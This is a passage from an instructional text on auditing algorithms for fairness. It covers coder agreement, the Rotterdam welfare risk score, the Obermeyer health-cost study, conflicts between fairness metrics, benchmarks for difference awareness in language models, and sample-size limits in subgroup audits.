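Thirty interviews can produce several hundred pages of transcript, and a researcher with a favourite theory will find passages that support it. Coding makes the reading more systematic. The researchers write a codebook, which lists themes with a definition and examples for each, and then label every passage to which a theme applies. Two people should label a sample independently before they compare their labels.

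Suppose two coders each read 100 passages from the hospital's interviews and mark those that describe time pressure.

| | Second coder marks it | Second coder doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| First coder marks it | 65 | 5 |
| First coder doesn't | 10 | 20 |

They agree on 85 passages, so the observed agreement is 0.85. But both mark most passages, and two people who did so at random would often agree as well. The first coder marks 70% and the second 75%. By chance, both would mark a passage 0.70 × 0.75 = 0.525 of the time and both would leave it unmarked 0.30 × 0.25 = 0.075 of the time, which gives an expected agreement of 0.60. Cohen's kappa measures how much of the remaining room for agreement the coders filled:

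kappa = (observed − expected) / (1 − expected) = (0.85 − 0.60) / (1 − 0.60) = 0.625

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more than chance. On a common scale, values from 0.61 to 0.80 count as "substantial" agreement, though the cut-offs are arbitrary. For comparison, *Deep learning for gradability classification of handheld, non-mydriatic retinal images* cites values of 0.58 and 0.64 for retinal specialists judging whether a photograph was good enough to grade. It also cites a value of 0.83 from another study, but warns that the high proportion of ungradable images in that study could have influenced the figure.

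Kappa depends on how common a theme is. If one coder had marked only 10 of 100 passages and the other 11, and they had still agreed on 85, the expected agreement would be about 0.81 and kappa would fall to 0.20. They would have agreed on only three of the passages that either of them marked. A report should therefore give the whole table along with kappa, especially for rare themes such as explicit discrimination.

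The 15 disagreements are often the most useful result because they can show the coders which definitions to sharpen and test on fresh passages. For example, one coder may have counted "the interpreter was slow" as time pressure when the other didn't. Some qualitative researchers reject this measure of agreement because they regard coding as interpretation, in which a second reader may notice something else of value. They have a point, since two coders with the same background can agree closely and miss the same thing. But a hospital that plans to count themes and act on the totals needs to know whether another reader would have counted them the same way.

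### Reading the records and their history

Old documents can explain how a dataset's categories came to be used when nobody at the institution remembers. For example, a hospital's old training manual might have told nurses to write "poor historian", a medical phrase for a patient who can't give a clear account, whenever communication was difficult. An AI assistant trained on those notes could have learned to treat the phrase as a sign of low urgency. Its error rates might show a gap between patient groups, but they wouldn't reveal the manual's role in it.

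A researcher studying the history of a setting chooses documents and their authors, much as an interviewer chooses people. Laws, manuals and minutes give the official view. Complaints, court rulings and the papers of claimants' or patients' groups help to balance it. For each category in the data, the researcher asks who introduced it, why, whom it singled out and whether its meaning has changed.

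*Motherhood in the Datafied Welfare State* (van Schie, Candidatu and Huyskes, 2025) applies this approach to a risk score that Rotterdam used from 2018 to 2021 to look for welfare fraud. The consulting firm Accenture trained the model on past fraud cases with 315 variables, some of which recorded caseworkers' personal impressions. The model scored each recipient between 0 and 1, and the city selected roughly the top 10% for investigation. In 2023, journalists at Lighthouse Reports published tests of the model showing that non-Dutch mothers in financial difficulty were among the profiles with the highest risk scores, and that their scores were higher still if they were young and spoke little Dutch.

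Van Schie and colleagues argue that the city could have foreseen this. Their history begins with welfare rules built around a male breadwinner, under which officials judged mothers by their moral behaviour. In the 1970s, publicly funded research on Surinamese and Antillean families linked Black kinship and single motherhood with reliance on welfare. From that decade on, Dutch governments increasingly tied benefits to efforts to find work, and politicians often portrayed people who couldn't comply as possible cheats. Later debates about the "failure of multiculturalism" portrayed migrants as not having integrated.

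With this history in mind, the researchers examined the indicators a city alderman listed in a public letter in August 2021. They selected 14, including these eight. The most important indicator in the model scores 100.

| Indicator | Relative importance | Rank among 315 | Removed in 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Age | 100.00 | 1 | No |
| Days since receiving a language requirement | 15.15 | 11 | Yes |
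| Days excused from job applications for medical reasons | 13.82 | 13 | Yes |
| Length of current relationship | 12.44 | 14 | No |
| Mother's age at birth of first child | 11.17 | 16 | No |
| Number of children | 10.85 | 17 | No |
| Being a woman | 9.90 | 19 | Yes |
| Spoken Dutch | 3.84 | 49 | Yes |

The last column shows why the history is useful. In 2021 the city removed sex and several language indicators but kept the number of children and the mother's age at the first birth. Someone who knew how closely Dutch welfare officials had watched mothers would have recognised both as proxies worth testing. Van Schie and colleagues also found no indicators for how much welfare a person had received, over what period, or whether the person met the legal conditions for it. Almost none of the variables had a direct causal connection with fraud.

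The researchers' claim that anyone could easily do such an analysis before release is plausible but still needs a proper test. They knew the journalists' results when they chose their 14 indicators, and it is easier to find a pattern after someone has described it. The importance figures also don't show whether a higher value raises or lowers the score. A fairer trial would give the variable list and the history to people who had never heard of the Rotterdam case and ask them to predict which groups the model would flag. Even so, the method needs only a list of variables and some reading, so a city could use it before paying anyone to build the model. It can help testers decide where to look, but they would still need to measure how large the gap is.

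Historical work has its own weaknesses. Archives often preserve officials' views of poor people but little of how those people saw officials. Researchers can also choose only the episodes that lead neatly to the present. Recording in advance which indicators look suspicious, and then publishing the ones that testing clears, helps limit this selectivity.

### Anticipating harm together

In a participatory workshop, people with different stakes in a system discuss what it should do and what could go wrong. They can identify harms that haven't happened yet and so don't appear in outcome data, and they can show where their interests conflict. For example, triage nurses may want fewer clicks, while patients may want to know why someone who arrived later was seen first.

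Workshops need some structure. Madaio and colleagues led product teams through choosing performance measures, the people most affected and the groups to compare, in two 90-minute sessions held two to six weeks apart. They encouraged the teams to continue the work between sessions, but none had discussed the topics by the second session, and three of the ten teams had not got beyond the initial interview. Organisations that expect employees to do this work in their spare time should expect similarly little progress.

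Differences in rank can discourage people from speaking openly in a workshop. A patient is unlikely to contradict a consultant physician who has just explained why there is no problem. Meeting patients separately first, with their own interpreter, makes it easier for them to raise concerns. The organisers should record every concern, who raised it and what became of it. They shouldn't drop a concern just because only one person raised it, since that person may be the only wheelchair user in the room.

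Tantalaki, Vei and Vakali (2025), in *ECHO*, offer a more standardised procedure that replaces discussion with a survey. It has four phases:

1. A language model proposes a list of stakeholders for the chosen field, and the researchers refine it.
2. The researchers combine each stakeholder with each type of bias and write a vignette, a short imagined situation, for every combination.
3. Annotators read the vignettes and choose up to two likely harms from a fixed list.
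4. The researchers put the answers in an ethical matrix, with stakeholders in the rows, biases in the columns and the anticipated harms in the cells.

A harm enters the matrix if at least half the annotators chose it. If no harm reaches half, the one chosen most often enters, along with any others within five percentage points of it.

Tantalaki and colleagues tried this on disease diagnosis and hiring. They produced 40 vignettes by combining five types of bias with four stakeholders in each field: the patient or applicant, marginalised groups of patients or applicants, the developer, and the institution. The annotators were 251 students at two European universities, mostly in computer science and other technical subjects. After a one-hour lecture on bias and harm, each student judged two vignettes, while GPT-4 judged all 40.

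For patients, worse health and well-being was the most common choice, or tied for most common, under every type of bias. Its share ranged from 47% when the hospital used the system in the wrong way to 80% when the model was too simple. For job applicants, the main worry was a lost opportunity, which 72% chose when the employer had tested the system on unrepresentative data. Less obviously, 42% of annotators expected the patient to feel alienated in the diagnosis vignette where automation replaced human contact.

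The researchers then used a chi-squared test to check whether the choice of harms differed between the five biases by more than chance would explain, running it once for each of the eight pairs of field and stakeholder. The difference was clear for marginalised patient groups (p = 0.001). Four other pairs had p-values between 0.07 and 0.10, which were significant only because the researchers had set a loose threshold of 0.10, and the remaining three were not significant. If the threshold is divided by eight to allow for the number of tests, only the first result remains significant. The data were also sparse. In the patient test, for example, 167 votes were spread over 45 combinations of bias and harm. Tantalaki and colleagues call the findings exploratory, which seems right.

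The students were mostly guessing about other people's lives, which is a larger problem for anyone who wants to use ECHO as a form of participation. Some chose "technology-facilitated violence" for vignettes that contained no violence. The researchers combined the human and GPT-4 answers, so the matrices don't show where the two differed. They also left out harms to society as a whole because these are hard to trace to a particular design choice. Because the harms came from a fixed list, the answers couldn't identify any that were missing from it.

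The hospital could still use the procedure as an inexpensive way to prepare a workshop. It might write a vignette in which a woman arrives at two in the morning with chest pain, describes it through an interpreter on a poor telephone line and receives a low urgency level. Former patients who had needed interpreters would judge the vignette using a list of harms, with space to add others. The workshop would begin with the answers they disagreed on.

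### Consultation without power

Critics of participation object that organisations often invite people to speak and then do what they had already planned. Participants give up an evening, and the organisation gets publicity. The meeting may even do harm, because the organisation can afterwards claim that the community supported the system.

Some evidence supports the criticism. Madaio and colleagues found that the teams they studied engaged little with the people their systems affected, and that business pressures led them to prioritise customers over marginalised groups. The study covered ten teams at three companies, so it can't show how common this is, but the incentive exists wherever the customer and the affected person are different people. A hospital buys triage software, for example, but the software's decisions affect patients. Participation also tends to be limited to staff. After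 the Thai fieldwork, Beede and colleagues began design workshops with nurses, camera operators and retinal specialists, but did not list patients among the participants.

Payment is the simplest remedy. Madaio and colleagues paid their participants, who were technology workers, and a cleaner who loses a shift to attend a workshop has a stronger claim to payment. The hospital should cover wages, travel, childcare and interpreting. Payment lets a wider range of people attend, but it gives them no influence over the decision and may make some reluctant to criticise whoever is paying. Paying them through a patients' organisation would reduce that risk.

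Participants have more influence when they are involved early. Tantalaki and colleagues note that the chances of fundamental change shrink as development advances and an organisation commits its resources. Patients consulted before the hospital signs a five-year contract can ask whether another interpreter would do more good than the software, while those consulted afterwards can discuss only details such as the colour of the screen. Early consultation is difficult because people find it hard to comment on something that doesn't exist yet, but vignettes and prototypes help.

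The right to stop the project is the strongest power a patient panel could have, and it meets the most resistance. Hospital managers can fairly object that they are legally responsible for care, that a panel of eight patients doesn't represent everyone, and that a veto could block a tool that would save lives. A narrower power would address much of these objections. The panel could pause the trial if the undertriage gap exceeds an agreed limit or if the vendor withholds the logs. The hospital's board could overrule the pause, but only in public and with written reasons. Both sides should agree on the limit before any results arrive, for the same reason that the hospital dates its specification.

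Publishing responses to concerns costs the least. The hospital would list each concern, what it decided, why, and who is responsible for any change, with identifying details removed. It could still refuse every request, but patients, journalists and regulators could see that it had. Payment and early invitations are worth having, but an organisation can offer both and still ignore everything it hears. The power to pause and the duty to answer in public make that harder. In Rotterdam, the alderman's letter listing the indicators came about three years after the city began using them.

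## Choosing the outcome and the measure of fairness

The patient panel can pause the hospital's trial if the undertriage gap exceeds an agreed limit, but the size of the gap depends on which patients count as urgent. The hospital could count everyone doctors later admit to a ward. But suppose doctors miss symptoms when they work through a telephone interpreter, and so admit patients who need one less often than equally ill patients who speak English. An assistant trained to predict admission would learn to rate these patients as less urgent. It could predict admissions almost perfectly for both groups and still leave patients who need an interpreter waiting behind people who are less ill.

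Construct validity is how well a measurement captures the concept it is meant to represent. Admission is easy to count, but it is only a proxy for urgency.

### The health-cost algorithm

Many US health systems run care management programmes, which give patients with complex needs extra help such as dedicated nurses and more appointments. Places are limited, so health systems use commercial software to choose patients. By industry estimates, these tools score about 200 million people a year. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) studied one such tool at a large academic hospital. They had its scores for 6,079 patients who identified as Black and 43,539 who identified as white, along with their medical records and insurance claims from 2013 to 2015.

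The algorithm used a year of claims, including diagnoses, medicines and costs but not race, to predict how much each patient's care would cost in the following year. The hospital automatically identified patients for the programme if their scores were above the 97th percentile, and asked doctors to consider those above the 55th.

The algorithm looked fair when judged on cost, the outcome it was designed to predict. Black and white patients with the same score went on to have similar costs. At the median score, these were $5,147 for Black patients and $4,995 for white patients. But Black patients were considerably sicker than white patients with the same score. At the 97th percentile, Black patients had an average of 4.8 active chronic conditions, compared with 3.8 for white patients. Black patients also had more severe diabetes, high blood pressure, kidney failure and anaemia.

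Both results can be true because hospitals and doctors spent, on average, $1,801 less a year on Black patients than on white patients with the same number of chronic conditions. Everyone in the study had insurance, so lack of cover can't explain the difference. Obermeyer and colleagues point to difficulties with transport, work and childcare, distrust of the health system, and the way doctors treat Black patients. Whatever the causes, an accurate forecast of cost would understate Black patients' needs.

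The researchers then simulated a selection without this gap. They replaced white patients above the threshold with sicker Black patients below it until the patients at the margin were equally ill. The share of Black patients among those automatically selected rose from 17.7% to 46.5%. A new model would probably raise the share less, because the simulation used patients' actual health, which a model has to predict. The researchers also used the hospital's data to train three models that differed only in their target. The table describes the 3% of patients whom each model scored highest.

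| Target | Black patients' share of the group | Share of all costs | Share of avoidable costs | Share of active chronic conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 14.1% | 16.5% | 18.7% | 10.5% |
| Avoidable cost (emergency visits and hospital stays) | 21.0% | 14.2% | 21.5% | 13.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 26.7% | 12.1% | 18.2% | 14.8% |

Changing the target from total cost to chronic conditions nearly doubled the share of Black patients. The new model found fewer expensive patients but covered almost as much of the avoidable cost, the part that better care might reduce. Even a hospital that mainly wanted to save money would have had little reason to prefer the original target.

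Doctors' judgement did not make up for the difference. Black patients were 19.2% of those who enrolled, and would have been 18.3% if the hospital had picked at random among patients with similar scores, a gap that chance could easily explain. The manufacturer repeated the analysis on 3.7 million patients and confirmed the bias. It then worked with the researchers on a version that predicted a combination of health and cost, which reduced the excess of chronic conditions among Black patients at the same score by 84%.

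### Checking whether a measure is valid

The hospital with the triage assistant can make the same check before it trusts any figure for the undertriage gap. It first defines urgency without mentioning any data, for example by calling a patient urgent if waiting an hour for a doctor would probably cause serious harm. Next it lists several candidate measures, including some it doesn't yet collect, and uses the interviews and old manuals to help identify whose condition each would record badly. Finally, it calculates the same disparity with each measure. The gaps in this table are invented.

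| How the hospital identifies urgent patients | Whom this records badly | Undertriage gap |
|---|---|---|
| Senior nurses judge from the triage notes | Patients with short, interpreted notes | 1 point |
| Doctors admit the patient | Patients who leave unseen, or whose symptoms doctors miss | 4 points |
| The patient dies or needs intensive care within a week | Patients who go to another hospital | 9 points |
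| A nurse interviews a sample again with an interpreter in the room | Patients who refuse, or who are too ill to be asked | 10 points |

The choice of measure matters because the four gaps differ. The nurses' judgement makes the assistant look best, probably because the nurses and the assistant read the same short notes. But the hospital shouldn't adopt the largest gap just because it is the largest. Deaths and intensive care are rare, so the gap based on them will be imprecise, and patients who agree to a second interview may differ from those who refuse. Still, a gap that grows as the measure depends less on the notes is good evidence that the notes are the problem.

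Second interviews with every patient would be too expensive. In such cases, Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel (2024), in *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink*, recommend collecting the true outcome for a subset of people. If nobody can observe the true outcome, as with unreported crime, they suggest simulating it under a range of plausible assumptions and checking whether the conclusion changes.

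They also show that a poor proxy can make useful information harmful. If two people have the same number of past arrests but one lives in a heavily policed neighbourhood, that person has probably committed fewer crimes, because it takes fewer offences there to collect the same number of arrests. If behaviour differs little between neighbourhoods, that person is also less likely to offend again, but still more likely to be arrested. Adding the neighbourhood to a model trained to predict arrests will therefore improve its predictions of arrests but worsen its predictions of crime. In general, developers should leave out information if, among people who are otherwise alike in the data, it raises the proxy but lowers the true outcome, or the reverse.

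Zanger-Tishler and colleagues tested this idea on a synthetic version of the health-cost data. They trained two models to predict future cost, one with 150 inputs and one with only the 128 that described current health, which left out past costs and demographic details. The smaller model selected more patients with at least three chronic diseases, and more Black patients, at every programme size. An organisation that can't change its target may still be able to reduce the damage by leaving out inputs like these.

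### Why measures of fairness conflict

Even with a perfect outcome measure, an examiner must choose which rates to compare. The two clinics' model had a higher false positive rate for the South side but a higher false discovery rate for the North side. Simple arithmetic shows why such conflicts are common.

Let p be the base rate in a group, PPV (positive predictive value) the share of flags that are correct, and TPR (true positive rate) the share of true cases that the system flags. PPV is one minus the false discovery rate. In a group of N people, the system correctly flags N × p × TPR of them. For each correct flag it makes (1 − PPV)/PPV wrong ones, so the number of wrong flags is N × p × TPR × (1 − PPV)/PPV. The group contains N × (1 − p) people without the condition, and dividing the wrong flags by this number gives the false positive rate:

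FPR = [p/(1 − p)] × [(1 − PPV)/PPV] × TPR

Suppose a court tool flags defendants who are likely to be rearrested. In each of two groups, 60% of the defendants it flags are rearrested (PPV = 0.6), and it flags 70% of those who are rearrested (TPR = 0.7). The base rate of rearrest is 0.5 in one group and 0.3 in the other.

| Base rate | True cases per 1,000 | Correct flags | Wrong flags | False positive rate |
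|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 500 | 350 | 233 | 233/500 = 0.467 |
| 0.3 | 300 | 210 | 140 | 140/700 = 0.20 |

The tool's flags are equally reliable in both groups, and it misses the same share of cases in each. Yet among defendants who would not have been arrested again, those in the group with the higher base rate are more than twice as likely to be flagged. If developers equalise the false positive rates, the positive predictive value or the true positive rate must differ, unless the base rates are equal, the tool makes no wrong flags, or it catches nobody. *Revisiting Technical Bias Mitigation Strategies* (Djiberou Mahamadou and Trotsyuk, 2024) notes that researchers often call this kind of conflict the fairness impossibility theorem.

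A better model doesn't remove the conflict. Suppose the clinics' developer halves the number of reliable South-side patients the model flags, from 140 to 70, and changes nothing else. Both sides of town now have a false positive rate of 10%. But the share of flags that are correct rises from 56% to 72% on the South side and stays at 40% on the North side, which widens the gap between them.

The theorem rules out exact equality, which few examiners need. With base rates of 0.30 and 0.33 and the same PPV and TPR as the court tool, the false positive rates would be 20% and 23%, a difference many institutions could accept. The base rates may also be wrong. If part of the difference between 0.5 and 0.3 comes from heavier policing, some of the "correct" flags are correct only about arrests. It therefore makes sense to choose which outcome to measure before debating the rates.

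### Matching the measure to the setting

The right measure depends on who suffers from each kind of mistake, as in the example of the two clinics. Djiberou Mahamadou and Trotsyuk describe a decision aid called the Fairness Tree, which separates punitive settings, assistive settings and settings with scarce resources. The table builds on these three categories.

| Setting | Who bears the worse error | Measure to compare first |
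|---|---|---|
| Detention or fraud investigation | People whom the system wrongly flags | False positive rate |
| Free rides or other help | People in need whom the system misses | Share of true cases flagged |
| Extra care with few places | People in need who fall below the cut-off | Share of true cases flagged; need at equal scores |
| A risk score that a professional interprets | People whose score understates or overstates their risk | Calibration: whether equal scores mean equal outcomes |
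| Recruitment without a reliable record of merit | Capable people who never get an interview | Selection rate |

None of these matches is automatic, as Matt Kusner and Joshua Loftus warn in a 2020 *Nature* article that Stoyanovich and Wood reprint in *Introduction and Algorithmic Fairness (Part 2)*. Equal selection rates for men and women make little sense in arrests for violent crime, because men commit more of it. Comparing only people who repay their loans raises the same problem as the diploma in the Duke Power case, since employers who discriminate against disabled people may have made it harder for them to repay. Removing ethnicity from the data doesn't help much if the remaining data include criminal records that reflect biased policing.

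The choice of denominator also affects how groups compare. The false positive share, which Amsterdam chose for its welfare model, divides the number of wrong flags by the size of the whole group. If two groups both have a false positive rate of 20%, but base rates of 50% and 30%, their false positive shares are 10% and 14%. The share measures how much of a community faces a needless investigation. The rate is more relevant to an innocent person who wants to know the chance of being investigated.

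The hospital has good reason to compare undertriage first, but it should also track overtriage. It needs to publish each group's rates as well as the gap between them. Otherwise it could close the gap by giving more English-speaking patients an urgency level that is too low.

### Measuring unfairness in generated text

A language model that drafts letters or answers questions doesn't flag people, so there is no obvious confusion matrix. Developers often use ready-made tests instead, which may measure very different things under the same name. *Toward Valid Measurement of (Un)fairness for Generative AI* (Truong, Zimmermann and Heidari, 2025) argues that many developers go straight from a broad worry to a scoring method without defining what would count as unfair.

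Their remedy resembles context specification, but they divide the definition of unfairness into three parts. One is the harm or benefit that people receive. Another is the morally arbitrary factors, such as race, which should make no difference to it. The last is the morally decisive factors, such as need, which may justify a difference. If b is the benefit, s the arbitrary factors and d the decisive ones, a system is fair when the distribution of b is the same for any two groups s and s′ with the same d:

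F(b | s, d) = F(b | s′, d)

Suppose the hospital adds a chatbot that explains discharge instructions. The benefit to patients is knowing when to come back, which the hospital could test by asking them to repeat the warning signs. The explanation should depend on a patient's diagnosis but not on their ethnicity. English proficiency is harder to classify because it might justify simpler wording but can't justify leaving out a warning sign.

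Truong and colleagues apply their scheme to three established measures of stereotyping. Marked Persons identifies words that set a marginalised group apart from a supposedly dominant one. Counterfactual Sentiment Bias changes the group or occupation in a prompt and compares how positive the answers are. Psycholinguistic Norms scores the emotions psychologists have attached to individual words. Their scales cannot be compared, and none has a threshold for when a difference becomes a problem. A sentiment score can also miss patronising praise. All three assume that every group warrants the same treatment, and two of them treat occupation as arbitrary, although it may reasonably affect the tone of a story.

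The scheme forces vendors to state their assumptions, so buyers can dispute them. It doesn't determine which factors are decisive, as its creators acknowledge.

### When treating groups differently is correct

Many tests for language models treat any difference between groups as bias. Wang, Phan and colleagues (2025), in *Fairness through Difference Awareness*, reviewed 37 fairness benchmarks and found that 32 of them rewarded models for ignoring group differences. But a model that ignores them can give wrong answers. If a US shop bans headwear, its manager may have to make an exception for an employee's hijab but not for a baseball cap, so a model that recommends the same rule for both gives bad legal advice.

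Wang and colleagues built eight sets of 2,000 questions to test what they call difference awareness. Four sets are descriptive, with answers that depend on facts such as law or employment statistics. The other four are normative, with answers that depend on values. One such question is whether an employer should make an extra effort to recruit an underrepresented group. In each set, half the questions call for distinguishing between groups and the other half for treating them alike.

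The researchers use two scores, DiffAware and CtxtAware. DiffAware is the share of questions calling for a distinction that the model answers with the right group. CtxtAware is the number of these correct answers divided by the sum of the correct answers and the cases where the model draws a distinction it shouldn't. A model that picks the right group in 600 of 1,000 questions that call for a distinction has a DiffAware score of 0.60. If it also favours one group in 200 of the 1,000 questions that call for equal treatment, its CtxtAware score is 600/(600 + 200), or 0.75.

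In late 2024, Google's Gemma 2 9B and OpenAI's GPT-4o scored at least 0.95 on older fairness tests but rarely above 0.75 on the new ones. Telling large models to avoid bias usually lowered their DiffAware scores. Some models that had correctly said women were overrepresented in an occupation changed their answer when told to be fair.

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Really Lack Difference Awareness?*, repeated the normative tests on ten models, including newer ones. They compared direct answers with answers after a follow-up prompt, averaging over three prompts, two of which asked for an unbiased answer while the third only repeated the question. The follow-ups lowered the score in 33 of 40 combinations of model and test. They then tried a procedure that first asks whether group membership matters in the situation and only afterwards asks for the answer. These are the DiffAware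 scores for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna, where guessing would give about 33%:

| Test | Direct answer | After a follow-up prompt | Asked first whether group membership matters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful assumptions | 17% | 1% | 42% |
| Harmful statements | 27% | 12% | 44% |
| Affirmative action | 77% | 25% | 90% |
| Cultural appropriation | 40% | 12% | 56% |

The last column overstates the improvement. On affirmative action, GPT-5.6 Luna answered that group membership mattered in 97% of questions, when it should have done so in half. Its accuracy on the whole set fell from 60% to 52%. The researchers also limited each answer to a single token (a word or part of one), so the models could not reason in writing and might do better in ordinary use. Scores also depend heavily on the wording of the prompt. *In-Situ Behavioral Evaluation for LLM Fairness, Not Standardized-Test Scores* (2026) reports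 that Gemma 2 9B's DiffAware score on affirmative action ranged from 0.02 to 0.83 across 22 combinations of prompts.

Developers can account in training for whether a demographic difference should affect the answer. *Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance* (Demir, Shen and colleagues, 2026) found that standard reinforcement learning, which trains a model to produce answers that a scoring program rates highly, improved answers overall but widened the gaps in quality between demographic groups. The researchers wrote about 2,500 pairs of prompts that differed only in race or gender and labelled each pair by whether the difference mattered to the answer. When it didn't matter, they trained the model to give answers of equal quality. One of their methods scores both answers under the same prompt, because the scoring program rated identical answers higher when the prompt described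 a white or male person.

One difficulty is deciding who writes the labels. Questions about the law on hijabs can be settled with an answer key, but people disagree about affirmative action, and Wang and colleagues acknowledge that recent US legal trends favour ignoring group differences. They advise users to choose the tests whose values fit their purpose and not to average scores across tests. An employer should ask its lawyers before treating the affirmative action answers as correct. In medicine, Djiberou Mahamadou and Trotsyuk report that patients may prefer systems that ignore race and gender, while clinicians may consider those details necessary for a diagnosis. A sensible test would therefore include, for each question, the reason the group should or shouldn't matter.

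### Who sets the objective

In the health-cost case, an auditor who checked only whether predicted costs matched actual costs would have approved the algorithm. *AI Audits Need a Power Test, Not Just a Fairness Score* (Ragnedda and Ruiu, 2026) describes the algorithm as "competently predicting the wrong thing" and argues that an audit that begins after an institution has chosen the objective may certify an unequal policy. The institution makes a political choice about what to predict, turns it into a technical target, and then presents it to the public with an auditor's approval. Ragnedda and Ruiu call this "bias laundering" and say it can happen without any intent to conceal discrimination.

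Their solution is to ask four further questions in every important audit. Who defined the problem, and what alternatives did they consider? Who controls the data, the model and the contract? Who benefits, and who bears the burden of errors, including the time people spend on appeals? Who can contest a decision and obtain a remedy? They also want affected communities to have a say in the objective before the system is used.

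Institutions can reasonably reply that auditors have no mandate to replace an institution's goals with their own. An elected council may lawfully decide to spend money on fraud checks, and a hospital may lawfully try to control its costs. If auditors substituted their own goals, an institution could choose an auditor who shared its politics, and audits of similar systems would no longer be comparable. On this view, auditors should disclose the institution's goal and its consequences and leave the choice to whoever is accountable for it.

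The reply is persuasive about goals but much less so about proxies. Obermeyer and colleagues called the choice to predict cost reasonable, since the programme aimed partly to save money. But they also showed that the algorithm failed Black patients by the standard of its stated purpose, which was to identify complex health needs. An auditor who reports such a failure holds the institution to its own goal. If a hospital openly said that it wanted only to cut costs, the auditor could still show which patients would lose their places in the programme under that goal and how many would gain places under a different one.

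Disclosure has little effect if nobody reads it or has the power to act on it, so it belongs on the first page of the audit report. For the triage assistant, that page would give the hospital's definition of "urgent", the undertriage gap under that definition and under those the hospital rejected, and the name of whoever chose the definition.

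## Choosing which groups to compare and at what level

So far the hospital has planned one comparison, between urgent patients who need an interpreter and urgent patients who don't, because a night nurse raised it. The assistant may also do worse for patients nobody has mentioned, such as deaf people or people with dementia, whose notes may also be short. But the hospital can't test every group. Dividing patients by sex (two groups), age (five), ethnicity (four), disability (yes or no) and need for an interpreter (yes or no) gives 160 combinations. If a tenth of the department's 6,000 monthly patients are urgent, each combination would have an average of fewer than four urgent patients a month.

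### Where the list of groups comes from

Legally protected characteristics, such as sex, ethnicity, age, religion and disability, are a sensible starting point. A gap between these groups can make the hospital liable, and their members have often faced discrimination before. The lists vary between countries (US frameworks leave out caste, for example), and the law rarely defines the boundaries between categories. *Algorithmic Fairness Beyond Legally Protected Groups and When Group Labels Are Unknown* (Mahamadou, Gichoya and Trotsyuk, 2025) cites research that found 14 ways of classifying race in 60 papers on fairness, and evidence that a small change in definition can double the measured disparity.

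Their own review of 73 studies of fairness in healthcare AI from 2020 to 2024 shows how much a list based on the law can leave out. Of the 73, 66 compared demographic groups, mostly by sex or race, while 14 used socioeconomic groups, 10 used clinical groups, and 4 used features of the institution, such as the make of scanner. None looked at disability, although many laws protect it, or at patients with limited English.

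The researchers then examined three predictive tools at Stanford Health Care in California. Between August 2024 and January 2025, they spoke to 28 patients, clinicians and developers, 20 individually and eight in two patient focus groups. They asked which people each tool might harm more than others, and identified 11 groups from the answers.

| Tool | Purpose | Groups identified |
|---|---|---|
| LabAlert | Predicts when a repeat laboratory test will show no change, so that doctors can skip it | Patients taking blood thinners; with low platelet counts; having chemotherapy; on dialysis; grouped by length of stay; with conditions such as cancer, heart disease or sepsis |
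| HeartRead | Looks for signs of a rare thickening of the heart muscle in electrocardiograms | Young Black athletes |
| SendOff | Predicts readmission within 30 days, to help decide who gets extra support after leaving | Patients with limited English; with low income, no insurance or unstable housing; from outside Stanford; with conditions such as diabetes, mental illness or frailty |

Illness or treatment defines six of the 11 groups, and language or poverty defines two. A statistician working from a standard demographic file would have missed most of these groups, because identifying them requires knowing how the tool could fail. One clinician explained that a patient who has recently bled and is restarting blood thinners needs several more days of tests even if the results look stable. Another expected LabAlert to trigger fewer alerts for dialysis patients, whose results fluctuate, so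 doctors might keep drawing blood unnecessarily. A HeartRead developer pointed out that an electrocardiogram suggesting disease in someone of Northern European ancestry can be normal in a young Black football player.

Most of these are suspicions, since the researchers didn't measure how the tools performed for each group, though a developer did say that earlier versions of SendOff had done worse for patients with certain conditions. All the interviews concerned a single health system, which recruited the patients through its own partnership programme. Interviews can also miss groups. One clinician couldn't think of any way LabAlert might be unfair to racial minorities, but that isn't evidence that it's fair to them. It would be safer to use the interviewees' groups alongside the legal ones than in place of them.

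The last step is to check combinations. In *Applied and Filtered*, Galdón-Clavell (2026) analysed about 497,000 pairings of a candidate with a vacancy at Barcelona Activa, the city's public employment agency. Among people aged 16 to 25, women's shortlisting rate was 94% of men's. Among those aged 46 to 55, the agency shortlisted 13.3% of men and 10.4% of women, a ratio below four-fifths. Comparing by sex alone or by age alone would not have located this gap. The hospital has 160 possible combinations, so it should choose those for which someone can describe a mechanism, as the HeartRead developer did.

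### When a group is small

Suppose an employer selects 15 of 30 Black applicants and 60% of a much larger number of white applicants. The ratio is 0.83, which passes the four-fifths rule. For a rate p among n people, the approximate 95% margin of error is:

1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n) = 1.96 × √(0.5 × 0.5/30) = 0.18

The underlying rate for Black applicants could therefore plausibly be anywhere from 32% to 68%. The table treats the white rate as exact and shows how slowly this range narrows as the group grows.

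| Black applicants, half of them selected | Plausible selection rate | Plausible ratio to the white rate |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 32% to 68% | 0.54 to 1.13 |
| 100 | 40% to 60% | 0.67 to 1.00 |
| 300 | 44% to 56% | 0.74 to 0.93 |
| 1,000 | 47% to 53% | 0.78 to 0.89 |
| 3,000 | 48% to 52% | 0.80 to 0.86 |

With 30 applicants, the result is consistent with both a severe disadvantage and a modest advantage. Lower selection rates require larger samples. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between 60% and 48%, an examiner needs about 270 people in each group. Detecting a difference between 10% and 8%, which is the same ratio, requires about 3,200 in each group.

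New York City's Local Law 144 requires audits of hiring software. In a worked example in the Rules of the City of New York's *§ 5-301 Bias Audit*, 16 of 32 Black applicants score above the median, which is 0.78 times the rate of the highest-scoring group. One more Black applicant above the median would have raised that ratio to 0.83. The rules let auditors leave a group out of the ratios if it makes up less than 2% of the data, but precision depends mainly on the number of people. In an audit of 100,000 applicants, an auditor could leave out a group of 1,900, which is large enough for a fairly precise estimate. The worked example covers only 168 people of known race, so groups of four exceed 2% and their ratios are included.

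Comparing every group with the highest-scoring one also distorts the results. When many groups are small, the highest rate is probably due partly to chance, which makes all the other groups look worse. This effect grows as an auditor includes more combinations.

A small sample can still be enough to show that a gap exists. In the Barcelona data, the agency shortlisted 3.5% of the 285 entries for non-binary candidates, or about ten, compared with 11.9% of entries for men. At the men's rate, it would have shortlisted 34. Galdón-Clavell reports that chance is an unlikely explanation but rightly calls the finding indicative. Each entry pairs a candidate with a vacancy, so the 285 entries may come from far fewer people, in which case the usual test would overstate the certainty.

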